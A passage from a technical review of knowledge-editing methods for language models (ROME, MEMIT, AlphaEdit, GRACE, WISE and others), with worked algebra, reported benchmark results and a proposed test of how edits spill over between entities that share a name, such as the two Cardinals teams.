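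Such controls may not be dependable. Fouilhé and colleagues cite an earlier finding that "context heads" and "memory heads" can swap roles when the conflict changes slightly. Even a reliable control would only set how much the model relies on the retrieved page, without making it check whether the page is about the right bearer of the name.

### How well AI Overviews match their sources

Google's widely used AI Overviews combine search, reading and memory. In April 2026 The New York Times published an analysis of them by Oumi, a startup that makes tools for building and checking AI models. According to the article, which also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, Oumi tested 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when they used Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, when they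 used Gemini 3.

The article reports that 37% of correct answers in October, and 56% in February, linked to websites that did not completely support the information. Oumi's own account, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), shows that these are percentages of all overviews, not just the correct ones, and that the comparison rests on only 158 searches. In the larger and more informative sample of 1,609 Gemini 3 overviews, 39% were correct and fully supported, 52% were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim, and 9% were wrong.

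Some failures resemble those in the experiments. One overview said there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the Hall's website, which lists him. Another said there were no credible reports of Hulk Hogan's death, directly above a news article about it. The second error may have come from an outdated memory, though the article reporting the error doesn't establish its cause. Neither error involved a shared name. Oumi did not count namesake confusions, so its figures do not show how often cases like the Munich publisher's occur.

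A Google spokesperson, Ned Adriance, replied that the study "has serious holes". He objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. Webb answers the first objection by noting that Gemini models score within about 3% of their SimpleQA results on a corrected version that Google made. The second objection is harder to dismiss, because the article's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour applies the error rate on these questions to all Google searches, many of which are easier or are not questions.

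AI models also did the marking, with GPT-5 judging whether the answers were correct and Oumi's own model judging whether the sources supported them. Webb reports that people checked small samples by hand, including 25 overviews for which almost all the support judgements were right. These checks provide some support for the striking 52% figure, but not much.

An unsupported claim may still be true, and may even have a source. Oumi compared each overview with the extracts that Google had linked, but Webb concedes that Gemini may have received other parts of those pages, or pages that Google did not list. The claim may also have come from the model's weights. A reader who wants to know whether a lifespan belongs to the bird or the fish would naturally check the linked page, which may not contain the figure.

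## How a single fact is edited in a model's weights

If a model gives the wrong lifespan for the red cardinal, and the error comes from its weights rather than from a retrieved page, one remedy is to change the weights. *Locate-then-edit* methods, the best-known kind of knowledge editing, alter one or a few matrices in the feed-forward blocks. They treat each matrix as a store of facts, although it has no separate entry for the bird to overwrite.

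A feed-forward block multiplies a token's vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. Researchers call the vector that goes into W the *key*, k, and the vector that comes out the *value*, v:

v = Wk

To store a value v under a key k, set W = vkᵀ, a grid in which each entry is one number from v times one number from k. If k has length 1, Wk equals v. Any other key k′ gives v multiplied by k·k′, the sum of the products of their matching numbers. That sum is zero if the keys are at right angles. If both keys have length 1 and point in nearly the same direction, it is close to 1, so Wk′ is close to v. A real matrix combines many pairs, so changing the value for one key also changes the values for keys that overlap with it.

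### Finding a place to edit

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the method ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. They chose where to edit by *causal tracing*, which runs the model three times. In the first run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the second, random noise added to the starting vectors of "The Space Needle" makes the model lose the answer. The third run repeats the second but restores one vector from the first. The effect of that vector is

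p(Seattle | noise, vector restored) − p(Seattle | noise)

Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. The feed-forward blocks contributed up to 6.6 points at this position, and attention only 1.6. ROME therefore edits a feed-forward matrix in a middle layer, using the key at the name's last token. Geva and colleagues later found that models gather facts about the subject at the same position.

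### Changing the value for one key

In one test, Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to treat Pierre Curie, a physicist, as someone who worked in medicine.

The first step is to find the key, k*. The software runs the name through the model after each of 50 short random openings, then averages the inputs to W at the name's last token.

The second step searches for the new value, v*, an output vector that makes the model likely to answer "medicine". The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Pierre Curie is a", so that the model still treats him as the same kind of thing.

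The third step changes W so that k* produces v*, with as little disturbance as possible to the existing keys K and values V:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk* = v*

This has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + r (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), where r = v* − Wk*

Here r is the difference between the wanted output and the current one. C = KKᵀ is the covariance matrix, which records the directions that existing keys commonly take. Nobody has a complete list of a model's keys, so the researchers estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text. The update is *rank-one* because it is the product of one column of numbers and one row.

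The formula also gives the effect on any other key k. Its value changes by r multiplied by

(k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

This fraction measures how much of the edit spills over to another fact.

### A bird's key and a team's key

In an invented example, each key has only two numbers and C is the identity matrix, so C drops out of the formula. The team's key is t = (1, 0) and the bird's is b = (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, and b·t = 0.8. An edit aimed at the bird adds r bᵀ to W. This changes the bird's value by r, as intended, but also changes the team's by 0.8r.

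A second edit could restore the team's old value, but the same overlap would apply 80% of that repair to the bird as well, undoing 64% of the original correction.

A more realistic C can reduce this spillover, though not equally for both bearers. Suppose the team is common in the sample, so that C has 10 and 1 on its diagonal instead of 1 and 1. An edit to the bird then carries 19% of its change to the team (0.08/0.424), while an edit to the team still carries 80% to the bird. In this example, ROME's formula protects the common bearer of a name from edits to the rare one, but not the reverse. The numbers are invented rather than measured, but they suggest that a test of locality should check the rarer bearer too.

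### Many facts at once

ROME handles one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) described in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, handles thousands. It starts from the assumption that the original W is the best fit to the old keys K₀ and values V₀, which means that

WK₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ

The new matrix, W + Δ, should be the best fit to the old pairs and the new ones (K₁ and V₁) together:

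(W + Δ)(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + V₁K₁ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second and rearranging gives the update:

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁

In practice, the software replaces K₀K₀ᵀ with a weighted estimate from sampled text. The weight sets how strongly the method favours old facts over new ones.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective. ROME requires the new value to be exact, while MEMIT allows some error. Allowing error does not make an edit more selective between two overlapping keys. With K₀K₀ᵀ equal to the identity matrix, MEMIT would apply 50% of the intended change to the bird and 40% to the team, so the team would still change 80% as much as the bird.

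MEMIT also divides each change among several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. The first layer makes a sixth of the change, the next makes a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last makes the rest. The method does not allow requests that give one subject two different answers for the same relation. For example, if the subject is simply "Cardinals", then "play in St. Louis" and "play in Glendale" would conflict, although both are true.

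### Protecting chosen keys

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, restrict an edit to directions that the protected keys hardly use. They take the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and compute a projection matrix P, which removes from any vector the part that lies in those keys' main directions. An update of the form ΔP then has almost no effect on them:

(W + ΔP)K₀ ≈ WK₀

If the team's key (1, 0) is protected, P sets the first number of every key to zero, so the bird's key becomes (0, 0.6). The update must still produce the change r from this shorter key, so it becomes r multiplied by the row (0, 1.67). The bird's value changes by r and the team's doesn't change, but the update is 1.67 times as large as before.

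The size of the update grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − c²), where c is the overlap between two keys of length 1. At an overlap of 0.99, the update would be about seven times as large. AlphaEdit also penalises large updates, so with keys this close it would probably make a smaller update that doesn't fully reach the new value.

A larger update can do more damage to other facts. Suppose the cardinal tetra, an aquarium fish, has the key (0, 1). The original edit to the bird would change the fish's value by 60% of r, and the edit that protects the team would change it by 167%. Protecting the fish as well would leave no direction in which to edit the bird. Real keys have thousands of numbers, so far more independent directions are available, but protecting more facts leaves fewer of them.

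The protection covers only the sampled keys, which may not include those for a rarely mentioned bearer of a name. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, add that the protection depends on finding the right key. They confirmed the main editing results on the original models, but found that AlphaEdit worked less consistently on newer ones and that its performance declined after about 5,000 edits.

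### Editing one fact after another

Corrections usually arrive one at a time, which can recreate the conflict between the bird and the team on a large scale. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, analyse this using one objective:

λ₁‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₂‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

The first term measures the error on new facts, and the second measures the error on old ones. The solution approaches ROME's exact edit as λ₁ grows without limit, and AlphaEdit's protection of old facts as λ₂ does.

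They then derive upper limits on how far the weights can grow after t edits. The limit rises in proportion to t if each edit ignores the earlier ones, and with log t if each edit takes account of the earlier keys. Their own method keeps a running total of the keys and revises W so that it always equals the solution for all the edits at once, and its limit doesn't rise with t. In the two-key example with exact constraints, solving for both requests together gives the bird its new value and the team its old one, so no repair undoes an earlier edit.

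These are worst-case limits, but in tests of 10,000 single edits on models including Qwen3-8B, the weights grew in the same order. The exact equivalence applies only to editing one layer, or several layers independently. It can fail for methods like MEMIT, because a change to an early layer alters the keys in later ones.

*Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) reduces interference by making r sparse, so each edit changes fewer numbers in the output. This can reduce the total damage, but the proportion of r that reaches the team still depends on the keys.

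### When the keys are the same

If the bird's key b and the team's key t are identical, then (W + Δ)b = (W + Δ)t for any Δ. No change to this matrix can give the bird a new value at that position without giving the team the same value, so protecting the team's key would block the edit.

This is not rare, because the left-to-right rule guarantees that prompts beginning with "Cardinals" produce the same key whether the next words are about eggs or cities. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) calls a related problem *key collision*, in which several edits about one subject require the same key to produce different values. MEMIT's edits then work much less well.

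Most pairs of subjects are much easier to separate. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) reports that the average overlap between the keys of different subjects is close to zero in Qwen2.5-14B. The overlap can reach about 0.5 for versions of the same product, such as two iPhone models, and edits to such similar subjects can fail. Names that end in the same word might overlap more.

An edit can affect the wrong person even when two people share only part of a name. In *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024), changing the native language of the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky to French also made the model give French as the native language of Vladimir Bukovsky. Among the models tested, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-J, larger ones had less overlap, but all had some.

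An editor could separate the keys by using "Arizona Cardinals" as the subject, but the edit may then fail when a user writes only "Cardinals". *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) found that adding a long context reduced a key's similarity to the original from 1 to between 0.2 and 0.9, and that rephrasing generally reduced it to below 0.4. This sensitivity to context helps to distinguish two things with the same name, but it can also prevent a correction from applying.

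A different kind of model might also avoid the problem. *Masked diffusion* models fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right, so words after a name can influence its key. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds that the last token of the subject is a good place to edit these models too. Edits became less reliable as the new answer grew longer, until the researchers included partly filled answers when computing the edit. These results don't show whether such models are better at keeping namesakes apart.

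### What the two-key example leaves out

The words of a question help select which attribute the model uses, so a question about the team's home city may still produce the right city after an edit that adds a new lifespan to the vector for "Cardinals". An 80% change in the team's value therefore does not mean an 80% chance of a wrong answer about the team. Even when two bearers of a name have identical keys, editing a fact about one may cause few wrong answers about the other if they have different kinds of facts.

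The two teams have no such protection for the kinds of facts they share, such as a home city or a last championship. An edit that changes the football team's city could also change the baseball team's, if the question mentions the sport only after the team's name. Later layers might still use the sport to correct the answer, or they might amplify the error. The algebra doesn't determine which will happen, because it describes only one matrix.

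### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

Locate-then-edit methods seem to assume that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J had learned. For each fact, they compared the causal-tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit at the same layer.

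At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this by only 0.1 percentage points. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, yet edits to those layers still worked.

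The 94.7% figure needs some care because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Much of the variation therefore probably comes from that one layer, and there was little left for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods, other measures of success and a second model. Tracing helped most when they also added noise to the name during the edit, as causal tracing does, but even then it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

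They suggest this is because many layers could store a given fact, and an edit in one can override what the model adds in others. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact. Tracing still helped identify which token position to edit, since ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than elsewhere. But a successful edit is not evidence that the old fact was in the edited matrix, or that it is gone from the model.

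In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) examined models after editing. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, attention in the middle and late layers did the most to promote the new answer, while attention and feed-forward blocks together suppressed the old one. This fits the idea that an edit overrides the old answer, although their method for estimating each component's contribution is observational.

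### Keeping edits in a side memory

Some editing methods leave the original weight matrices unchanged and store corrections separately, so they need a rule for deciding which prompts each correction applies to.

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces SERAC, which stores each correction as text. A small classifier estimates the probability that each correction applies to a new prompt. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second model answers using the prompt and that correction. Otherwise the original model answers. The classifier processes the whole prompt, so it can use a clue that comes after the name. Its training includes difficult near misses, such as a question about USS Sumner when the correction concerns USS Lawrence, but two teams with the same name would be even harder to tell apart.

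GRACE, which Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Aging with GRACE*, stores vectors instead of text. Each entry has a key, a replacement value and a radius. If a new prompt's vector falls within the radius of the nearest key, GRACE replaces a chosen layer's output with the stored value. Otherwise the layer works as usual.

With the two invented keys, the distance between bird and team is about 0.63. A radius of 0.7 around the bird's key would give the team the bird's full value, not just 80% of it, while a radius of 0.5 would not affect the team. If the team is later corrected too, GRACE gives each key a radius of half the distance between them, about 0.32. In models that write from left to right, GRACE makes the replacement at the last token of the prompt, where the vector can already include information from a clue that comes after the name. A small radius protects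 other facts but can miss rewordings of the same question.

*WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a compromise between the two approaches. It copies one feed-forward matrix and edits only the copy. For each prompt, it measures how much the copy's output differs from the original's, and uses the copy if the difference exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the smallest difference among the edited prompts. If the bird's correction were the only edit, the difference for the team prompt would be 80% of that for the bird prompt. This is below the threshold, so the original matrix would handle the team prompt. A later edit with a smaller difference could lower the threshold enough for the copy to handle the team prompt instead. Training is designed to prevent this by making the difference larger for edited prompts than for unrelated ones.

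To limit conflicts between corrections, WISE also divides them among several copies, changes a random subset of the weights in each, and then merges the copies. If each subset contains 20% of the weights, any two subsets have about 4% of all the weights in common.

Cao and colleagues developed MEGA, a method that adjusts the vectors in the middle and late layers while the model runs, without using a second matrix. It does this only when a detector classifies the prompt as within the scope of the edit. They tested it on single edits in two old models, so its behaviour with thousands of edits is unknown.

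## What tests of knowledge editing show about its side effects

Suppose an edit changes a model's answer about who coaches the Arizona Cardinals from Jonathan Gannon to Mike LaFleur. Researchers usually judge such an edit by three scores. *Efficacy* measures whether the model gives the new answer to the prompt used in the edit, *generalisation* measures whether it still does when that prompt is reworded, and *locality* measures whether unrelated answers stay the same.

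A poor edit can do well on all three measures. Many tests count an edit as effective if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. If LaFleur gets a probability of 0.02 and Gannon 0.01, the edit passes, although the model would hardly ever name LaFleur. A good generalisation score doesn't show whether the model has updated anything that follows from the change, such as where Arizona's head coach worked before.

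The locality score depends on which questions the test includes. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how these questions are chosen in the two most common datasets. CounterFact, which mostly contains edits to false answers, uses questions about other subjects with the same answer. For example, an edit to one person's employer is tested with a question about somebody else who worked at the same place. ZsRE uses factual questions about other subjects. Neither dataset matches subjects by name, so a test of an edit to the football Cardinals would include the baseball Cardinals only by chance.

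### Success when the model writes its own answer

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, collected 19,249 ordinary questions from three existing sets. When a model answered a question wrongly, they edited in the right answer. They then scored the same edits in two ways.

The usual way to test an edit relies on *teacher forcing*, in which the software supplies the correct answer so far and the model predicts only the next token. One of the edits concerned Grete Stern's husband, Horacio Coppola. If each of his names is one token and the model would begin with the wrong first name, the test records one error, inserts "Horacio" and gives credit if the model continues with "Coppola". The model then scores 50% for a reply that would have been wrong. The test also cuts the reply to the length of the correct answer, so it misses any false statement that would have come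 after that point.

In the realistic version, the model receives an instruction and the question and writes its own reply until it stops naturally. A second model then judges the reply. The table gives the scores as percentages.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, usual | Llama 2 7B, realistic | Llama 3 8B, usual | Llama 3 8B, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the one fact | 100.0 | 61.1 | 100.0 | 56.0 |
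| MEND (a trained network computes the edit) | 94.2 | 33.3 | – | – |
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 | 98.7 | 69.1 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 | 96.7 | 64.9 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 | 99.9 | 1.8 |
| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 | 91.0 | 12.1 |

The paper's main figure is Llama 2's average of 38.5% under realistic scoring, compared with about 96% under the usual scoring. Two editing methods, GRACE and WISE, lower that average considerably. Leaving them out raises the realistic average across all three models from 39% to about 56%. With these two methods, the models failed mainly by adding false text after the right answer, which is a different problem from never producing it.

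Scores also depended on how the prompt was worded. In one test on Llama 3, putting an instruction before the question cut GRACE's score from 99.8% to 41.2%, even with teacher forcing, while ROME's fell only from 98.5% to 93.0%. The extra words probably moved the prompt's vector outside the radius within which GRACE applies its stored correction.

### Edits that ignore the rest of the sentence

Even when an edited model gives the new answer, it may have learned only to say that word after that name. An overlapping team, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), tested this with negation in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*. They applied nine locate-then-edit methods to Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. One edit changed the model's answer for the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The researchers then had the model complete a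 sentence stating that her native language "is not", and recorded whether it still continued with "English".

On a version of CounterFact, the edited Llama 3 gave the new answer to 96–98% of the ordinary prompts and still gave it to 67–77% of the negated ones. The researchers also made the edit with the negated sentence, so that the training target was "is not English". When they then asked what the language was, the model gave the answer the edit was meant to exclude 76–86% of the time.

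In a separate test, the model had to judge whether the edited statement was true. After MEMIT edits, Qwen gave the new answer to 93.4% of the CounterFact prompts but judged only 37.3% of the same statements correctly.

Liu and colleagues conclude that editing relies on shortcuts, much as an adversarial attack does when it finds a small change that forces a particular output. The negation results are somewhat weaker evidence for this than they look, because models can mishandle "not" without editing too, as they did in Zhang, Li and Wu's fine-tuning experiments. One dataset, Wiki-Counterfact, was also a clear exception, as the edited Llama 3 gave the new answer to only 4–8% of its negated prompts. Edits worked less often on this dataset even without negation, at 65–78%, but the gap shows that words after the name can affect an edited answer.

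The negation tests matter for shared names because these editing methods make their change at the last token of the name. In a question such as "Where do the Cardinals play in baseball?", the clue to which Cardinals are meant comes after that token, as "is not" does. An edited answer that persists despite "not" might also persist despite "in baseball". This is an inference, because the negation tests involved no shared names.

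### What follows from an edit

After a model is edited to say that Arizona has a new head coach, some of its other answers should change and many should not. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built an early test of this called RippleEdits, with 4,000 edits and about 19 to 27 further questions per edit. They counted only successful edits and questions for which the model had given the relevant facts correctly before the edit. The editing methods' average accuracy on these questions ranged from 38% to 66% across the models.

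The most relevant questions here test other facts about the edited subject. For instance, editing a model to give the musician Prince a new sibling should not change its answer about who his mother was. When the researchers used ROME to edit randomly chosen facts in the first 7-billion-weight LLaMA, the model answered only 39% of such questions correctly afterwards. When they left the weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", it answered 70% correctly. Locality questions about other subjects would not reveal this damage.

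Popular subjects were harder to update consistently. After edits with ROME, GPT-J got 53.8% of logical consequences right for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, possibly because popular subjects have more connected facts to revise. The models are all obsolete, so these percentages are mainly useful for comparing types of question.

An edit can also leave the old fact recoverable through indirect questions. Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025), in *ThinkEval*, used AlphaEdit to change Harry Potter's school in Llama 3 8B from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny, an American school in the same fictional world. The model gave the new school when asked directly. But of the 100 chains of questions the researchers had mapped from Harry Potter to Hogwarts, 80 still led there after the edit. One chain asks which house he belongs to (Gryffindor) and then which school that house is part of.

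They multiplied the probabilities of getting the original answer at each step of a chain, before and after the edit, and scored the chain by dividing the second product by the first. If a two-step chain had probabilities of 1.0 and 0.8 before the edit and 0.8 and 0.5 after, it would score 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. Their overall measure, *indirect fact recovery*, averages these scores and gives shorter chains more weight. They tested five methods on 1,406 chains and measured how well related facts survived. On Llama 3, AlphaEdit had a recovery score of 0.509 and a preservation score of 0.890. ROME's were 0.134 and 0.685. ROME seems to have blocked more routes to the old fact partly by damaging true facts along the way.

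A perfect result on both measures may be impossible for an edit like this one. Gryffindor is a house at Hogwarts, so a model that keeps this fact and the fact that Harry is in Gryffindor can always infer his old school. A real change of coach creates fewer such conflicts, though a model that still associates Gannon with Arizona's other staff and recent seasons could infer his name from them.

### Changes that locality scores miss

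Locality scores usually compare an edited model's answers with a dataset's answers, which assumes that the model knew those answers before the edit. Liu and colleagues checked this for 2,000 ZsRE locality questions and found that the unedited Llama 3 8B agreed with the dataset on only about 33% of them. Its teacher-forced score was 40.6% on the questions where it agreed and 37.6% on the rest. Because this score hardly differs between known and unknown facts, it is a poor way to detect lost knowledge.

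They propose comparing the model with its earlier self. One measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

D = Σ p_before(token) × log [p_before(token) / p_after(token)]

A simpler measure is the share of the k most likely next tokens before the edit that remain in the top k afterwards. With k = 1, this is the percentage of questions for which the most likely first token stays the same. The table shows Llama 3 8B's scores after 2,000 ZsRE edits made together. PMET is a variant of MEMIT.

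| Method | Efficacy | Usual locality score | Same top token as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 38.1 | 38.6 | 100.0 |
| MEMIT | 92.3 | 43.3 | 46.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 90.8 | 45.3 | 32.6 |
| PMET | 93.2 | 47.8 | 13.1 |

Every edited model here scores higher than the unedited one on the usual measure of preserved knowledge, and the model edited with PMET scores highest, even though PMET changed the model most by the new measure. One possible reason for the higher scores is that thousands of edits in ZsRE's style teach a model to answer in the short form that the dataset expects.

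The new measure has the opposite weakness because it counts any change in the first token, and a model that begins with "He" instead of "The" may still state the same fact. An agreement rate of 13% shows that PMET affects unrelated questions much more widely than the standard score suggests, but it doesn't mean that the model lost 87% of its knowledge.

In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for changes without relying on written questions. They added random noise to the starting vectors of the tokens in prompts about edited facts, then ran these inputs through the model before and after editing. Their test, EVK-Bench, has 6,000 such inputs and compares the vectors at the end of the network. On Llama 3, the average similarity between the vectors before and after editing was 83.3% for AlphaEdit and 52.1% for ROME. These figures measure how much the model's internal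 vectors changed, and are hard to translate into wrong answers.

The noise also can't substitute for a shared name, because it produces starting vectors near that of "Cardinals", whereas the football team and the baseball team start from exactly the same vector.

### Damage from many edits

*Beyond Local Edits* reports results from a sequence of 1,000 edits. Before any editing, Llama 3 8B scored 39.5% on the ZsRE answers the edits were meant to teach. After ROME's edits it scored 1.5%, and its locality score fell from 32.0% to 0.2%, so the model had practically stopped working on these questions. AlphaEdit reached 93.7% on the edits with no loss in ZsRE locality. ROME made its edits one at a time, while the other methods worked in batches of 100, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

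Yang and colleagues report that under their realistic scoring, average success dropped to about 10% after only 1,000 edits. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* reports much better results for sequential editing. Its researchers borrowed a step from AlphaEdit and set each method to preserve earlier edits as well as the model's original knowledge. After 20 batches of 100 edits, even with the older MEMIT method, Llama 3 gave the new answer to 98.2% of the CounterFact prompts. The two results are hard to compare because the scoring and methods differed, but the second is consistent with the mathematical argument for updates that take account of earlier edits.

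Preserving the edits is easier than preserving the rest of the model's behaviour. On CounterFact, Llama 3's locality score was 90.0% before editing, and fell to 70.1% with MEMIT and 77.2% with AlphaEdit. Liu, Chen and colleagues add a penalty to AlphaEdit for changing the model's predictions on the noisy inputs. This raised locality to 80.0% and the similarity on EVK-Bench from 83.3% to 84.4%. Newer methods have reduced the damage, but none of those tested removed it. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit declines after about 5,000 edits, which suggests that the problem returns at a larger scale.

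### Several edits to one subject

Tests that make several edits to one subject are more directly relevant to shared names, because when two teams' names produce the same key, editing facts about both teams is much like editing a single subject repeatedly.

Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, began with a small experiment using MEMIT on GPT-J. They kept the total number of edits constant but gave each subject one, two or three of them. Efficacy and generalisation scores fell as the number of edits per subject rose. Locality and the model's general ability to predict text hardly changed, so those two measures alone would not have revealed the problem.

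CounterFact seldom reveals this problem because it averages only 1.1 edits per subject. Duan and colleagues therefore built a larger dataset with 22,064 edits to 4,503 subjects. The film *Double Xposure*, for example, gets a new location, year and running time. These changes don't contradict one another, so a method that stored each fact separately could make all three.

The researchers tested six editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, comparing edits to one subject with the same number of edits to different subjects. They repeated each test 30 times with different examples. ROME, MEMIT and PMET all did considerably worse when the edits all concerned the same subject. The other three methods showed little difference, but they were less effective to begin with.

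Duan and colleagues tested whether later edits damaged earlier ones by varying whether the first and last edits in a sequence concerned the same subject. When they did, the first edit scored much lower at the end of the sequence. The researchers linked this to the keys in a further test with two edits. When both edits concerned the same subject, their keys had a similarity close to 1, and the first edit survived less often than when the subjects were different.

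Suppose a developer corrects the football team's home city and then the baseball team's, using prompts that begin with "Cardinals" both times. If the keys are nearly identical, the second correction should weaken the first, just as editing the film's running time can weaken an earlier edit to its location. The risk may be greater for the teams, because both edits change a home city but push the model towards different answers.

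These experiments measured how one edit affects another, whereas most facts about the second team would come from pretraining. The RippleEdits results partly fill this gap by showing that a single edit can damage what the model learned about the same subject during pretraining.

### Giving a picture a new name

A related failure occurs in models that process images as well as text. In *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2026) edited such models to give a different name to the person or thing in a picture. One edit was meant to make a model identify a photograph of the actor Jack Webb as another actor, Joseph Cotten, without changing anything about Webb himself. But when asked "Who is the actor Jack Webb?" without a picture, edited models tended to answer "Joseph Cotten". Wu and colleagues call this *entity identity confusion*.

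The benchmark has 1,545 edits and was tested with six methods on four models. The table gives results for one of the models, LLaVA-1.5. The confusion score measures how closely the model's answer to the text-only question matches the new name, so a lower score is better.

| Method | New name for the picture | Confusion score | Other pictures unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 32.4 | 26.1 | 100.0 |
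| Fine-tuning, language layers | 99.4 | 99.1 | 24.3 |
| Fine-tuning, vision part | 99.9 | 26.1 | 18.8 |
| MEND | 99.0 | 97.2 | 86.8 |
| KE (similar to MEND) | 99.2 | 96.1 | 16.3 |
| SERAC | 99.6 | 75.4 | 2.0 |
| IKE (worked examples in the prompt) | 100.0 | 66.9 | 14.4 |

The unedited model scores 26.1 because the benchmark uses teacher forcing and gives credit for each matching token. For example, one pair in the data is "County Tipperary" and "County Waterford", which share the word "County". The scores therefore measure the share of matching tokens, not the share of people misidentified, but the rise from 26.1 to 99.1 is far too large to be an effect of the scoring.

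The researchers think the models still recognised Webb and learned that his name is "Joseph Cotten", rather than learning that the picture shows Cotten. To check, they asked about the picture indirectly, with questions such as whether the man in it was best known for playing Joe Friday (Webb's role) or Holly Martins (Cotten's). LLaVA chose the original person's answer 92.2% of the time before editing and 92.1% after MEND. However, the original person's answer was always option A, so a model that tended to choose A would get the same result. Open questions about the new person provide better evidence. LLaVA scored 40.4% on these before editing and 38.8% after MEND, although MEND had taught it to give the new name almost every time.

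The amount of confusion depended heavily on where the edit was made. Fine-tuning an early language layer instead of a late one cut LLaVA's confusion score from 99.1 to 45.1, and the same change cut MEND's from 97.2 to 59.7. Editing only the vision part caused no confusion, because text-only questions don't use that part, but it badly disrupted recognition of other pictures. SERAC and IKE caused a good deal of confusion even though they keep corrections outside the original weights.

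An ambiguous name resembles the picture in this experiment. Suppose a model takes "Cardinals" to mean the baseball team, and a developer wants it to mean the football team. The model's facts about both teams are correct, and only its preferred reading needs to change. An edit that rewards the answer "Arizona" could succeed by teaching the model that the baseball team plays in Arizona. The model would then have merged facts about the two teams, which is harder for a user to notice than a wrong reading of the name. This is an extrapolation from images to text, and from four older models, but efficacy scores would not reveal such an error.

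### A test for shared names

None of these experiments tests whether editing a fact about one bearer of a name changes the model's answers about another. The closest result is the edit about Vladimir Mayakovsky that also changed the model's answers about Vladimir Bukovsky, who shares only his first name.

A direct test would use pairs that share a name, such as the two Cardinals teams, and include only those for which the unedited model correctly answers the same question about both. Researchers would change that fact for one of the pair, then ask the model about the other and let it write its own answer. If it gave the newly edited answer, that would indicate that the edit had spread, while a different wrong answer would suggest more general damage.

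Some answers would change after any edit, so each pair needs a comparison subject with a different name. It should be about as well known as the second bearer and have the same kind of fact. The effect of the shared name is then

D = (accuracy lost on the second bearer) − (accuracy lost on the comparison subject)

In an invented example, if accuracy fell from 100% to 70% for the second bearers and from 100% to 95% for the comparison subjects, D would be 30 − 5 = 25 percentage points. A dummy edit that "changes" a fact to the answer the model already gives would show how much damage comes from the editing procedure alone.

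The researchers should also test every pair in both directions, because an edit to a common bearer may harm a rare one more than the reverse. They should put the clue before the name in half the questions and after it in the other half, and measure how similar the keys are each time. If identical keys are the cause, D should be large when the clue comes after the name and much smaller when it comes before it. If D is large in both cases, the interference must arise elsewhere, and separating the keys would not fully fix it.

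## Correcting facts by further training

A developer who wants a model to place the football Cardinals in Arizona doesn't have to choose a matrix to edit. Fine-tuning needs only questions with the right answers, and it lowers the same kind of loss as pretraining, usually on the answers alone. Many developers use *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each original matrix W₀ as it was and trains a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices:

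W = W₀ + BA
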